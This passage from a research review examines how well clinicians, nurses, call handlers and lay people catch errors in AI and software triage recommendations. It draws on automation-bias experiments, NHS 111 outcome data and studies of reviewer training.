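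The physicians also made little use of good advice. With AI help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right 79% of the time. Their accuracy rose much more when all three of their diagnoses were counted, from 16.1% to about 60%. Many apparently added the AI's suggestion to their list without putting it first. This is sensible in dermatology, but a triage nurse has to choose one level. Some of the physicians' resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been reluctance to follow any advice, which would mean a low c and not necessarily a high d′.

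Comparing the students and physicians avoids the problem of different tasks but has another weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. More students than physicians met this definition, by an adjusted 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), but someone who ignored the AI could meet it too. With an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, a physician who never looked at the AI's answer would get two given images wrong 78% of the time (0.885²). If the students knew less dermatology, more of them would count as deferential even without deferring more than the physicians did. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had lower unaided accuracy than the others (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

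LLM explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own reliability. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with LLM explanations and 0.08 without AI. If this held for triage, a department could ask nurses how sure they were and send the cases they were least sure about for a second opinion.

### Experience helps, but experts still follow wrong advice

An older experiment on mammograms avoids the problem of low starting accuracy. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked on a standard scale, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez treats the results as a warning sign rather than settled evidence. The d′ and c values in the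 table are rough estimates based on the published percentages.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the recommendations were right. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on correct recommendations would have concluded that beginners were as good as experts. When the recommendations were wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but its accuracy still fell by nearly 37 points.

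The d′ of zero for inexperienced radiologists probably understates their ability, because the calculation counts an error as missed even if they rejected the wrong suggestion but chose another wrong category. The very experienced group had only five members. Nobody rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so harder images may explain part of the drop. Even so, more experienced readers had both a higher d′ and a lower c. Knowledge and deference may not be as separate as the hypothesis assumes, because people who know more may also feel freer to disagree.

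A larger analysis complicates the picture further. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including dermatologists judging skin lesions and specialists judging growths in the bowel. In five datasets they could compare people who did well without AI with people who did badly. They found no systematic difference in d′ or c between the two groups. (They count accepting correct advice as a hit, which leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

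Berger and colleagues calculated d′ only for cases where the person had at first disagreed with the AI, so this result may not contradict the idea that knowledge raises d′. Knowledge may help mainly before that point, when the person forms a first answer. In a yes-or-no task, anyone who disagrees with a wrong AI has the right answer, and knowledgeable people have the right answer more often. They can therefore catch more errors overall even if they handle each disagreement no better than anyone else. In the same data, people who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it.

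On average, people in these datasets rejected most of the AI's wrong advice mainly because they rejected most of its advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. If an override counts as a hit when the AI is wrong and as a false alarm when it is right, these averages give a hit rate (H) of 0.80, a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.66 and a d′ of only about 0.4.

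A randomized trial that Sánchez reviews found something similar with LLMs. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for physicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to catch errors, because a nurse who agrees with the software all day gets little practice at deciding without it. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

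### Lay people choosing a level of care

These experiments concern diagnosis, but Bean, Payne and colleagues studied a decision much closer to triage in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each person imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios and, for each, chose one of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the correct option for each scenario.

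| | Correct level of care | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs alone, given the full scenario** | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| **People using LLMs** | at most 44.2% | at most 34.5% |

Using an LLM did not significantly improve people's choice of care compared with the control group. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

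Part of the failure came before an LLM gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A lay user has to supply the information as well as judge the answer, and may not know which details matter. Two people described a sudden, severe headache, a sign of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room, which would sound reasonable to someone who didn't know the danger.

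The conversations also show how well participants sorted good suggestions from bad. The LLMs mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking suggestions at random would have given 34.0%, so participants chose only slightly better than chance.

Newer models would probably do better, particularly if they asked for missing symptoms. The scenarios were imaginary, and real pain might make people more careful or more frightened. No clinicians took the same test, so it didn't measure how much clinical knowledge would have helped. Some lay users steered a conversation away from an LLM's mistake.

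### Doctors without triage training

General clinical knowledge may also not be enough. *Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors* (Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) reports on four junior doctors who worked regularly in a German emergency department but had no training in the Manchester Triage System. They assigned Manchester levels to 124 written cases, adapted from one day's patients, without access to the flowcharts. Two experienced instructors in the system set the correct levels, and a third settled disagreements.

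The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The untrained doctors scored 0.68 for agreement with the correct levels, and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, scored 0.67. The triage-trained raters scored 0.91, but they had helped to set the correct levels. Their agreement with each other, 0.82, is a fairer benchmark.

The doctors then saw ChatGPT's level and explanation for each case and could change their minds. Their agreement rose only to 0.70, which was not a significant improvement. If they had always chosen the better of the two answers, they would have reached 0.84, about the level of the trained raters. Usually at least one of the answers was good, but the doctors couldn't tell which.

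The doctors tended to undertriage, putting 17.3% of patients at the least urgent level when only 7.3% belonged there. ChatGPT tended to overtriage, putting 12.5% at the most urgent level when only 4% belonged there. For the five patients who needed immediate treatment, the doctors chose the right level in 18 of 20 ratings, and ChatGPT's advice led one doctor to correct one of the two mistakes. So these doctors could recognise a patient in immediate danger, but they had more trouble ranking everyone else, which is what triage training teaches.

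Four doctors are too few to represent all clinicians without triage training, and withholding the flowcharts made the task harder than it would be at work. The ChatGPT version dates from May 2023. A better model would give better advice, but the doctors would still need to know when to follow it.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers may defer more to an AI if they see its answer before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's first. Seeing the AI's diagnosis first increased the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with LLM explanations. The study's definition of deference is less of a problem for this comparison because random assignment should have made the groups about equally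 skilled.

The evidence is still thin. The increases among lay people were not statistically significant after adjustment. The 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference amounts to three or four doctors. Seeing the AI first also made no difference to average accuracy once everyone had judged each image twice. People who saw it first did worse when it was wrong, but it was right most of the time.

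The closest test in acute care is *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), in which 35 trauma clinicians from six American health systems watched 12 video cases of injured children. Under a time limit, they decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery, a judgement similar to the first decision point in the ESI. In some cases, a simulated AI summarised the patient's information during the video but gave a recommendation only at the end. A quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

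Many clinicians had already answered by the time a recommendation appeared, and they seldom changed their minds. They switched from a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation in only two of 31 instances, and from a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation in 15 of 66. Answering first protected them from most of the bad advice but also kept them from benefiting from most of the good advice.

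Overall, the clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summaries and recommendations as without AI. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant effect of whether the recommendation was right, but only 102 decisions involved a wrong one, so they could have missed a moderate effect. In 31 of those 102, the clinician had moved on before the recommendation appeared. The task was also hard, with only about 55% of decisions correct without AI. One surgical resident told the researchers that going against the AI might be harder in real life, because a junior doctor would assume that its training reflected the best standards.

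Judging first therefore seems to lower c more than it raises d′. This is probably worthwhile for a triage nurse who is better than the tool. If the reviewer is worse than the tool, it may reduce the number of correct decisions, but could still be worthwhile if the tool's rare errors are dangerous and the reviewer can recognise them.

Catching a wrong recommendation also takes time. Mastrianni and colleagues review three experiments on time pressure, none with experts. In one, people in a hurry answered faster when they saw the AI's recommendation first, with about the same accuracy. In another, people who saw a wrong prediction at the start were better at moving away from it when they had more time. The time saved by showing the recommendation first is therefore most useful when the triage desk is crowded, which is also when nurses have the least chance of noticing that the recommendation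 is wrong.

Berger and colleagues go further and propose never showing the reviewer the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. In simulations using the ten datasets, this method was more accurate in every dataset than giving people the AI's advice, and 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall.

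The proposed method poses a risk for triage because it was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. Cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too, so the first person may agree with the error, and then nobody reviews the case again. When the first person and the AI did disagree, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The method was still more accurate on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but that average counts every error equally. A hospital that considers undertriage a much more serious error would have to check which patients were in the 23% of cases the AI got wrong.

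The method also needs more staff. In these datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. At the invented desk with 240 patients, that would mean 53 to 118 second opinions in ten hours. A department could reserve its most experienced nurse for these second opinions. In the simulations, accuracy rose most when the second person was a high performer.

### The missing experiment on triage nurses

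No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given triage nurses deliberately wrong AI advice and counted how often they caught it. The closest study of nurses concerned remote patient monitoring. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University tested about 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses with three AI tools on ten historical cases, according to Ohio State TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025). The participants judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* reports that accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60% and inaccurate ones sharply reduced it. The study included too few licensed nurses to show much about whether experience protects against wrong advice.

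Research on emergency nurses has mostly examined their attitudes. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* reports a 2025 survey in nine emergency departments in Shanghai, where nurses had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. The survey measured their intention to use such systems, not whether they noticed the system's mistakes. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study, found that nurses recognised both the value and the risks of AI triage but were vague about their own responsibilities when using it. This could affect their response criterion (c), since a nurse who isn't sure who is responsible for an override may be slower to make one. Neither study provides the data needed to calculate a hit rate (H) or false-alarm rate (F) for a working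 triage nurse.

In a good experiment, triage nurses, doctors without triage training and lay people would assign triage levels to the same patients, with the AI sometimes right, sometimes one level too low and sometimes one level too high. Some participants in each group would work without AI, to show how accurate each group is without it, and the researchers would randomly vary whether the others chose a level before seeing the AI's. The experiment would need many participants, because a nurse who catches 60% of errors in the long run could by luck catch as few as 8 or as many as 16 of 20 planted errors, so a short test would be a poor measure of any one nurse's ability.

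## Call handlers and receptionists who work with triage software

Experiments with planted errors are scarce, but England has years of records from people without clinical qualifications who use triage software every day. On the NHS 111 telephone line, health advisers work through the questions in NHS Pathways. Clinicians then reassess about half the calls, so researchers can compare two judgements of the same patient.

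### An NHS 111 call from start to finish

Suppose a father calls about his four-year-old daughter, who has a fever and a stomach ache. After the opening questions about emergencies, the screen shows a drawing of a body that matches the girl's age and sex, and the adviser picks the area of the main symptom. If the father can't say which symptom is worse, the adviser should ask a clinician for advice, according to NHS Pathways.

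*An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* explains that each answer determines the next question, until the adviser reaches a symptom of a condition that the answers can't safely rule out. Questions about the most dangerous conditions come first, so a call that ends after a few questions is usually serious. The result, called a disposition, specifies a type of service and a time limit, such as contacting a primary care service within six hours.

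*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports that NHS 111 sends about 24% of callers straight to emergency care and 8% to a general practice, dentist or pharmacy, and advises 15% to look after themselves. It passes about half to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, phones the caller back, asks about the symptoms again and chooses a new urgency level.

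NHS Pathways follows rules written by paramedics, nurses and doctors, and does not use machine learning. NHS 111 is still a useful guide for newer tools, because any telephone or online tool depends on what a worried person reports, and a health service must decide which calls a clinician should hear again. Its error rates don't apply to those tools, because clinicians can deliberately write cautious rules, whereas a chatbot may unintentionally be not cautious enough, as ChatGPT Health was with asthma. NHS 111 also can't provide evidence of how well lay people spot a tool's mistakes, because its advisers have no authority to overrule the software.

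### Two assessments of the same patients

Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, compared the urgency levels set by advisers and clinicians for 98,946 calls to three providers between April 2019 and October 2020. Clinicians made the level less urgent in 74% of calls and more urgent in 12%. Of the calls that advisers had marked for care within one hour, clinicians downgraded 92%, and 17% went down to self-care or no urgency. Clinicians also moved 9% of the "within 24 hours" calls up to two hours or less. They were most likely to upgrade calls about chest pain.

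The 2025 study linked the same calls to hospital records, because disagreement alone doesn't show who was right. Within 24 hours of the clinician's assessment, 21% of the patients had gone to an emergency department, been admitted to hospital, or both. Sexton and colleagues found that the advisers' levels were more sensitive and the clinicians' more specific at every cut-off. With "care within six hours" as the cut-off, the advisers' levels identified 93.5% of the patients who went to an emergency department, and the clinicians' levels identified 80.4%. With "care within one hour" as the cut-off, specificity was 65.4% for advisers and 97.7% for clinicians.

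The table uses a two-hour cut-off, and its percentages are calculated from the published counts. The last two rows cover only patients who went to an emergency department and had an urgency level recorded there.

| Share marked for care within two hours | Adviser | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| **All callers in the study** | 71% | 20% |
| **Patients who went to an emergency department** | 78% | 49% |
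| **Patients who did not go** | 70% | 13% |
| **Patients rated immediate or very urgent on arrival** | 82% | 55% |
| **Patients rated standard or non-urgent on arrival** | 73% | 43% |

Clinicians could get figures like these by being better at telling sick patients from well ones or by being less cautious. The measure d′ from signal detection theory can separate the two explanations, but the result depends on the reference standard. If the standard is whether the patient went to an emergency department, d′ is about 0.3 for the advisers' levels and 1.1 for the clinicians'. Among patients who went, d′ for telling very urgent patients from standard and non-urgent ones is about 0.3 for both groups. The clinicians do slightly better at cut-offs of one hour and six hours, with a d′ of about 0.3 compared with 0.2 for the advisers.

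The two comparisons are biased in opposite directions. One favours the clinicians because patients heard their advice last, and patients often go to hospital when a nurse has just told them to, which makes the nurse's advice look right. The other, which covers only patients who attended hospital, is biased against the clinicians because it leaves out everyone they correctly kept away. The clinicians' real advantage in distinguishing urgent from non-urgent patients probably lies between the two estimates, and some of their apparent gain in accuracy comes from using a higher threshold for calling a patient urgent.

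That higher bar led to some undertriage. Of the 3,003 patients whom emergency department staff rated immediate or very urgent, the clinicians had given 493 a level less urgent than care within six hours. These 493 were 16.4% of that group and 0.5% of all calls. About half of them were admitted, and more than a third were children under five. About 1,470 patients were admitted within a day although the clinician had judged them non-urgent, which may also indicate undertriage, but 63% of them went home within a day and a few had come in for planned treatment.

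### Variation between services and clinicians

Clinicians at the three providers used the same software, and the providers employed a similar mix of staff, yet the odds of potential undertriage were about six to seven times as high at one provider as at another. Among individual clinicians, when undertriage was defined as an unexpected admission, the odds were about 16 times as high near the top of the range as near the bottom. The odds of potential undertriage were also 1.66 times as high for calls of five minutes or less as for calls lasting 10 to 15 minutes, possibly because clinicians had skipped some of the software's questions.

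These odds ratios describe the extremes, but the middle half of clinicians in Sexton and colleagues' 2023 study downgraded between 69% and 79% of their calls, a fairly narrow range. Neither study measured how much individual advisers differ. Advisers may well be more consistent because they have to follow the script, but a service that lets clinicians use their judgement should expect some clinicians to miss more than others.

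The 2025 study has other limits. It covers only calls that NHS 111 passed on, so it can't show how many people the service wrongly told to stay at home without a second assessment. It compares advisers using NHS Pathways with nurses using a different program, Odyssey, so the nurses' better results can't be attributed to their training alone. Much of the data comes from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government was urging people to protect the NHS. Some patients also got worse after the call, which no reviewer could have detected.

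### Where the caution comes from

Advisers may choose cautious triage levels because they lack the knowledge to rule out danger, because the clinicians who wrote the software made it cautious, or because advisers aren't allowed to lower the software's recommendations.

Lewis and colleagues compared advisers and clinicians who used the same software, NHS Pathways, in 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. Clinicians recommended care at home in 31% of their calls, and advisers working alone did so in 0.9%. Advisers also sent ambulances about twice as often (5.3% compared with 2.4%). In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, the same group had found a similar pattern among adults.

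The clinicians' extra reassurance did no visible harm. Children they advised to stay at home had lower odds of going to an emergency department within 48 hours than children who got the same advice from an adviser. Those who went anyway were not significantly more likely to be admitted, although the confidence interval (odds ratio 1.2, interval 0.8 to 1.8) does not rule out a moderate increase.

Clinicians differ from advisers in more than knowledge, so this may not show that the caution comes from the staff. Clinicians may depart from the algorithm, and NHS England expects them to apply their own clinical knowledge instead of relying solely on the software. They also receive different calls. If an adviser hands over a call that is likely to end in self-care advice, the recommendation is recorded as the clinician's. Lewis and colleagues could not determine whether the advisers or the algorithm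 were the main source of the caution.

The software is one source of caution. Its questions stop at the first condition that the adviser can't safely exclude, so doubt leads to more urgent care. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 47.2.0* describes a change for adults who have recently had a fit and are not sure whether their stroke symptoms began within the last ten hours. The software now treats "not sure" as "yes" and recommends an ambulance, which the adviser would have to send however confident they felt.

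The people who write the software's rules can also make it less cautious without changing the staff. When people who have recently started a medicine or changed its dose are asked when the next dose is due, they can no longer answer "within the next 2 hours" or "within the next 6 hours". The software now tells them to speak to a primary care service within 12 or 24 hours. NHS Digital's *NHS Pathways system update clinical release note release 50.2.0* explains that the change is meant to reduce pressure on primary care where possible. Setting any triage threshold involves a value choice of this kind, and advisers will have applied this one from the day of the update.

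Removing the adviser doesn't seem to make triage less cautious. On NHS 111 online, patients answer the questions themselves, without an adviser. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* reports that of 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024, 10% ended with an ambulance, 11% with emergency treatment and only 8% with self-care. On the telephone line in September 2018, 13.2% of calls led to an ambulance and 9.5% to an emergency department, while 13.8% of callers got no recommendation to use another service, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*. The comparison is rough because the years and the users differ. The 13.8% may also include people who hung up, since Lewis and colleagues found that a category with the same name in their data consisted of callers who had ended the call early.

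The rules on overriding the software also make triage more cautious, and would do so even if every adviser had excellent judgement. An adviser who thinks the software has underestimated or overestimated a problem can bring in a clinician, but can't choose a less urgent level without one. Any overtriage therefore stands unless a clinician has time to look at the call.

There is less direct evidence about the advisers' own attitudes. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier observations of call handlers deferring decisions to clinicians. Seven ambulance paramedics interviewed for *Paramedics' perceptions and experiences of NHS 111 in the south west* (2020) raised caution and liability. However, they were describing other people's motives, and they saw only patients who had been sent an ambulance.

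The software and the rules can explain most of the caution even if staff are not anxious, though nobody has measured how much the staff add. A better test would be to play the same recorded calls to advisers and nurses, and randomly choose who may depart from the software's recommendation. If advisers who were allowed to depart from it still sent nearly everyone to a doctor, the more likely cause would be a lack of knowledge or confidence.

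Non-clinical triage isn't always cautious enough, either. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* followed 40,261 patients who contacted NHS 111. Of the 1,200 who died or needed organ support within 30 days, 310 had been told to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care, so the triage had a sensitivity of 74.2%. Some of those 310 will have deteriorated long after the call. Still, rules that are cautious about familiar dangers may not be cautious enough about a new disease, and an adviser has little medical knowledge of their own to help them notice.

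### Receptionists and online requests

In general practice, the patient usually fills in a form alone and a member of staff reads it later. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* found in its case studies that this person may be a receptionist, a pharmacist, a nurse, a trainee or an established GP. Unlike an NHS 111 adviser, they can't hear the patient hesitate, and they have to call or write back to ask what the patient meant.

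*Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a triage tool in several UK practices. Patients, or relatives on their behalf, chose one of about 100 questionnaires. A set of rules suggested which team should deal with the request, how urgently, and whether by phone, video, text or in person. A second program compared the patient's free text with a list of worrying phrases and could only make the suggestion more urgent. A patient who mentioned chest pressure on the wrong form might therefore still get attention, but reassuring phrases could not correct a suggestion that was too urgent.

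Staff could accept all three suggestions with one click or change each of them. Some practices gave this job to a rotating team of doctors, and others to administrative staff with clinical oversight and support. A receptionist doing this job therefore had more freedom to overrule the software than an NHS 111 adviser, but had no script to follow and probably had less training. Auditors could use the tool's records to reconstruct its reasoning after an incident, but staff couldn't see that reasoning while they were deciding. Wilson and colleagues don't report how often anyone overrode a suggestion, so it isn't known whether receptionists accepted more of them than doctors did.

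The deployment also created or moved work. After triage, someone had to contact the patient, agree on a time and book the appointment, and this was often not the person who had made the triage decision. Some patients reportedly had to make more effort to get an appointment. Practices that couldn't keep up with online requests closed the form after receiving a certain number. Wilson and colleagues found possible time savings in some practices but no evidence that triage had become more or less accurate.

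To prepare for the tool, the practices replaced eight urgency labels based on time, such as "24-hour", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label had a matching new one, so the share of patients at each level should have stayed about the same, but it shifted significantly before the algorithm had any influence. In a before-and-after study of such a tool, a change caused by the new labels could easily look like an effect of the software.

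In *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, Swedish health professionals said they often glanced at the AI's report and were mainly interested in what the patient had written. They found some reports incomplete or out of date. A GP who reads "tired, and my old mole is itching" can ask the question that the form left out, but a receptionist may not know to ask it.

*Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* (2024), by England's health safety investigators (HSSIB), found that online tools did not always collect the information practices needed to decide on care. In one case described by Pulse, a patient with a history of skin cancer sent a second request that didn't flag this history. The practice triaged it as routine, and the diagnosis came late. The investigators found only a limited number of incidents, some involving deaths, but thought many others had probably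 gone unreported. They studied online consultation tools in general, so the incidents can't be attributed to AI.

### AI triage in English general practice

AI will soon sort many more patient requests. An AI triage tool in the NHS App is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* of July 2026. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians information to help them prioritise care. During a trial at a Sussex practice with 23,000 patients, the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%.

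A shorter phone queue is welcome, but it doesn't show that patients were triaged correctly. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* notes that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether they had switched from phoning to online requests, or whether the practice's total workload fell. If the same patients sent forms instead of calling, receptionists may have had a queue of forms to handle instead.

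NHS Digital's *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion* says that AI-assisted triage "will include clinical review". The value of that review depends on which requests a clinician sees. If the clinician sees only those that the tool sends to the practice, a patient whom it wrongly directs to a pharmacy or self-care may never reach a reviewer.

There is little independent evidence on AI triage. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of AI-supported triage, none of which tested it on real patient data in routine general practice. ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024) lists an ongoing University of Manchester randomised trial of AI triage in PATCHS, an online consultation system. The university plans to include at least 20 practices with the AI and 20 that will get it later, with at least 2,928 urgent and emergency requests between them. The researchers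 will mainly compare how quickly practices complete these requests before and after getting the AI. They will also measure its accuracy and how many practices use it.

The team helped to develop the system. In a summary published by the Health Research Authority, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage*, the team says the system has already reduced delays for urgent patients in a small number of practices. Random assignment should make the new result more convincing than that earlier claim. Speed is a sensible outcome to measure for urgent requests, but a request the AI wrongly marks as routine could wait for days without slowing the urgent queue. To learn what receptionists add, the researchers would also need to record who accepted or changed each suggestion, and have triage-trained clinicians check a random sample of the requests marked as routine.

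## What training reviewers achieves

A hospital that promises to "train reviewers" has to decide what to teach them, because trained staff can have learned very different things. A new NHS 111 health adviser spends six weeks learning to run NHS Pathways and finishes without a clinical qualification. An emergency nurse may have twenty years of clinical experience but have learned nothing about the software that now suggests triage levels.

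### Three kinds of training

In the earlier example, the tool puts a 58-year-old woman with diabetes, nausea, sweating and an aching jaw at level 4. A call handler who doesn't suspect a heart attack needs training on clinical content, meaning the warning signs of dangerous conditions and how fast those conditions get worse. This training should raise d′, which measures the reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

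A junior doctor might suspect a heart attack but choose level 3 because the woman is walking and talking and has normal blood pressure. That doctor needs training in the triage scale, since the ESI normally assigns level 2 to a high-risk patient even if she is stable. The same training would do little for the call handler, who never suspected a heart problem.

An experienced nurse might know all this and still leave the woman at level 4, because the nurse assumes the software has accounted for her diabetes. The nurse also needs to know about the tool. A general AI literacy course, which teaches that LLMs make fluent and confident mistakes, might lower c, the amount of doubt the nurse needs before overriding. Teaching this tool's known failures, such as that it never asks about diabetes, could also raise d′, because the nurse would know which recommendations to doubt.

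### Clinical teaching

A search found no trial that taught some reviewers more medicine and tested whether they caught more AI errors than untaught reviewers. The nearest evidence is a survey at Imperial College London, *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful* (Waldock, Lam and colleagues, 2025). It showed 148 final-year medical students GPT-3.5's answers to ten old exam questions. About half the answers were wrong, and the students had to decide whether each one was right and explain how they knew.

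On the median question, 61% of students judged the answer correctly, or 56% after the researchers excluded those with vague or inaccurate reasons. Guessing would have given 50%. Results varied a lot by topic. Of the students who responded, 83% recognised a wrong answer about an abnormal heart rhythm, but only 59% recognised one about blood in the urine. This gap suggests that the students did not have a general ability to spot AI mistakes, though some wrong answers may have been more obvious than others.

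When asked which official teaching had helped, the students mostly named pathology and interactive case-based sessions. Their opinions are weak evidence that this teaching did help. Pathology may also have come up often because of the questions used, since 62% of the students' sound explanations relied on a specific pathology test and only 14% on a symptom. Call handlers and triage apps have mostly symptoms to work from. Of the students who answered a question about "clinical prompt engineering", which means writing medical instructions for an LLM, only 5% knew what it was.

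### Training in the triage scale

Working triage nurses could be much more accurate. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 triage nurses from four Swiss hospitals each assigned ESI levels to 30 written cases. They chose the correct level for 59.6% of cases, undertriaged 26.8% and overtriaged 13.6%.

Short courses seem to raise such scores, at least for a while. Pontisidis, Bellali and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of triage training on nurses with Emergency severity index*, gave Greek hospital nurses a five-hour online course on the ESI and the Australian Triage Scale, with 40 practice scenarios. The nurses' knowledge and accuracy rose on both scales, and they undertriaged and overtriaged fewer cases. Three months later, some of the gains had gone. The nurses no longer rated their own triage skills significantly higher than before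 the course.

The study had no untrained group. Its test had only eight written cases per scale, and it favoured the course because the researchers took the cases from the same two manuals they had used to design the teaching. The results also cover only the 117 of 154 nurses who completed all three rounds of questionnaires. If the nurses who dropped out were less interested in triage, the average nurse may have forgotten more than the results suggest.

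*The first positive evidence that training improves triage decisions in Greece* reports a gain from even less teaching, a 45-minute presentation on the Swiss Triage System. The 36 emergency nurses who watched it gave more correct answers when tested two weeks later. They answered the same questionnaire both times, so some of the improvement may have come from remembering the questions. Pontisidis and colleagues cite a better-controlled American crossover trial, in which researchers randomised the order of training for 25 emergency nurses. Training helped them classify children's cases more accurately.

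None of these nurses had an AI recommendation to check. Scale training could still help with that task, because a nurse who can work out the right level alone can compare it with the software's answer. Berger and colleagues found that people who do better without AI also do better with it. It is unknown whether a five-hour course improves unaided accuracy enough to matter in case review.

### Does training make clinicians agree?

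Roberts (2026), however, writes in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* that clinicians who prioritise the same referrals disagree on about a third of them and do not improve much with training. If that were true of triage in general, there would be little point in scale training.

Roberts cites two papers by the same Australian group, and only the later one tested training. In *A training programme did not increase agreement between allied health clinicians*, Leggat, Harding and colleagues (2011) studied clinicians in an office that received referrals for a community rehabilitation programme. The clinicians attended four one-hour workshops meant to make their decisions more consistent. An independent occupational therapist then rated 201 referrals without seeing the office's priority ratings. The therapist and the office disagreed on about 30% of referrals, and kappa,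 weighted by the size of each disagreement, was 0.50. An earlier study in the same setting, before the workshops, had found about the same level of agreement.

The claim is accurate for that office, but it rests on one before-and-after comparison in a service where patients wait for rehabilitation and nobody had to decide within minutes from a patient's colour and pulse. The clinicians were already experienced, which may have left them less to learn from four hours of workshops. Agreement also differs from accuracy, because two raters who correct different mistakes can both become more accurate and still disagree as often as before.

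Roberts's own experiment suggests that explicit criteria can reduce disagreement, although it tested LLMs, not people. With a short prompt, 23 models varied widely in how accurately they triaged 20 invented referrals. When the prompt also gave triage rules and examples for most of the urgency categories, the variance in accuracy between models fell about fivefold, mainly because the weaker models improved. A workshop might help people more if it gave them a written list of examples to use afterwards, but the rehabilitation study didn't compare different kinds of workshop.

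### The trial of AI-trained physicians

The clearest evidence on AI literacy comes from a study in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

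Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, alongside the usual sources. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each one, for their final choice and for the next steps they proposed. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in marked the answers.

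| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| **Correct first-choice diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

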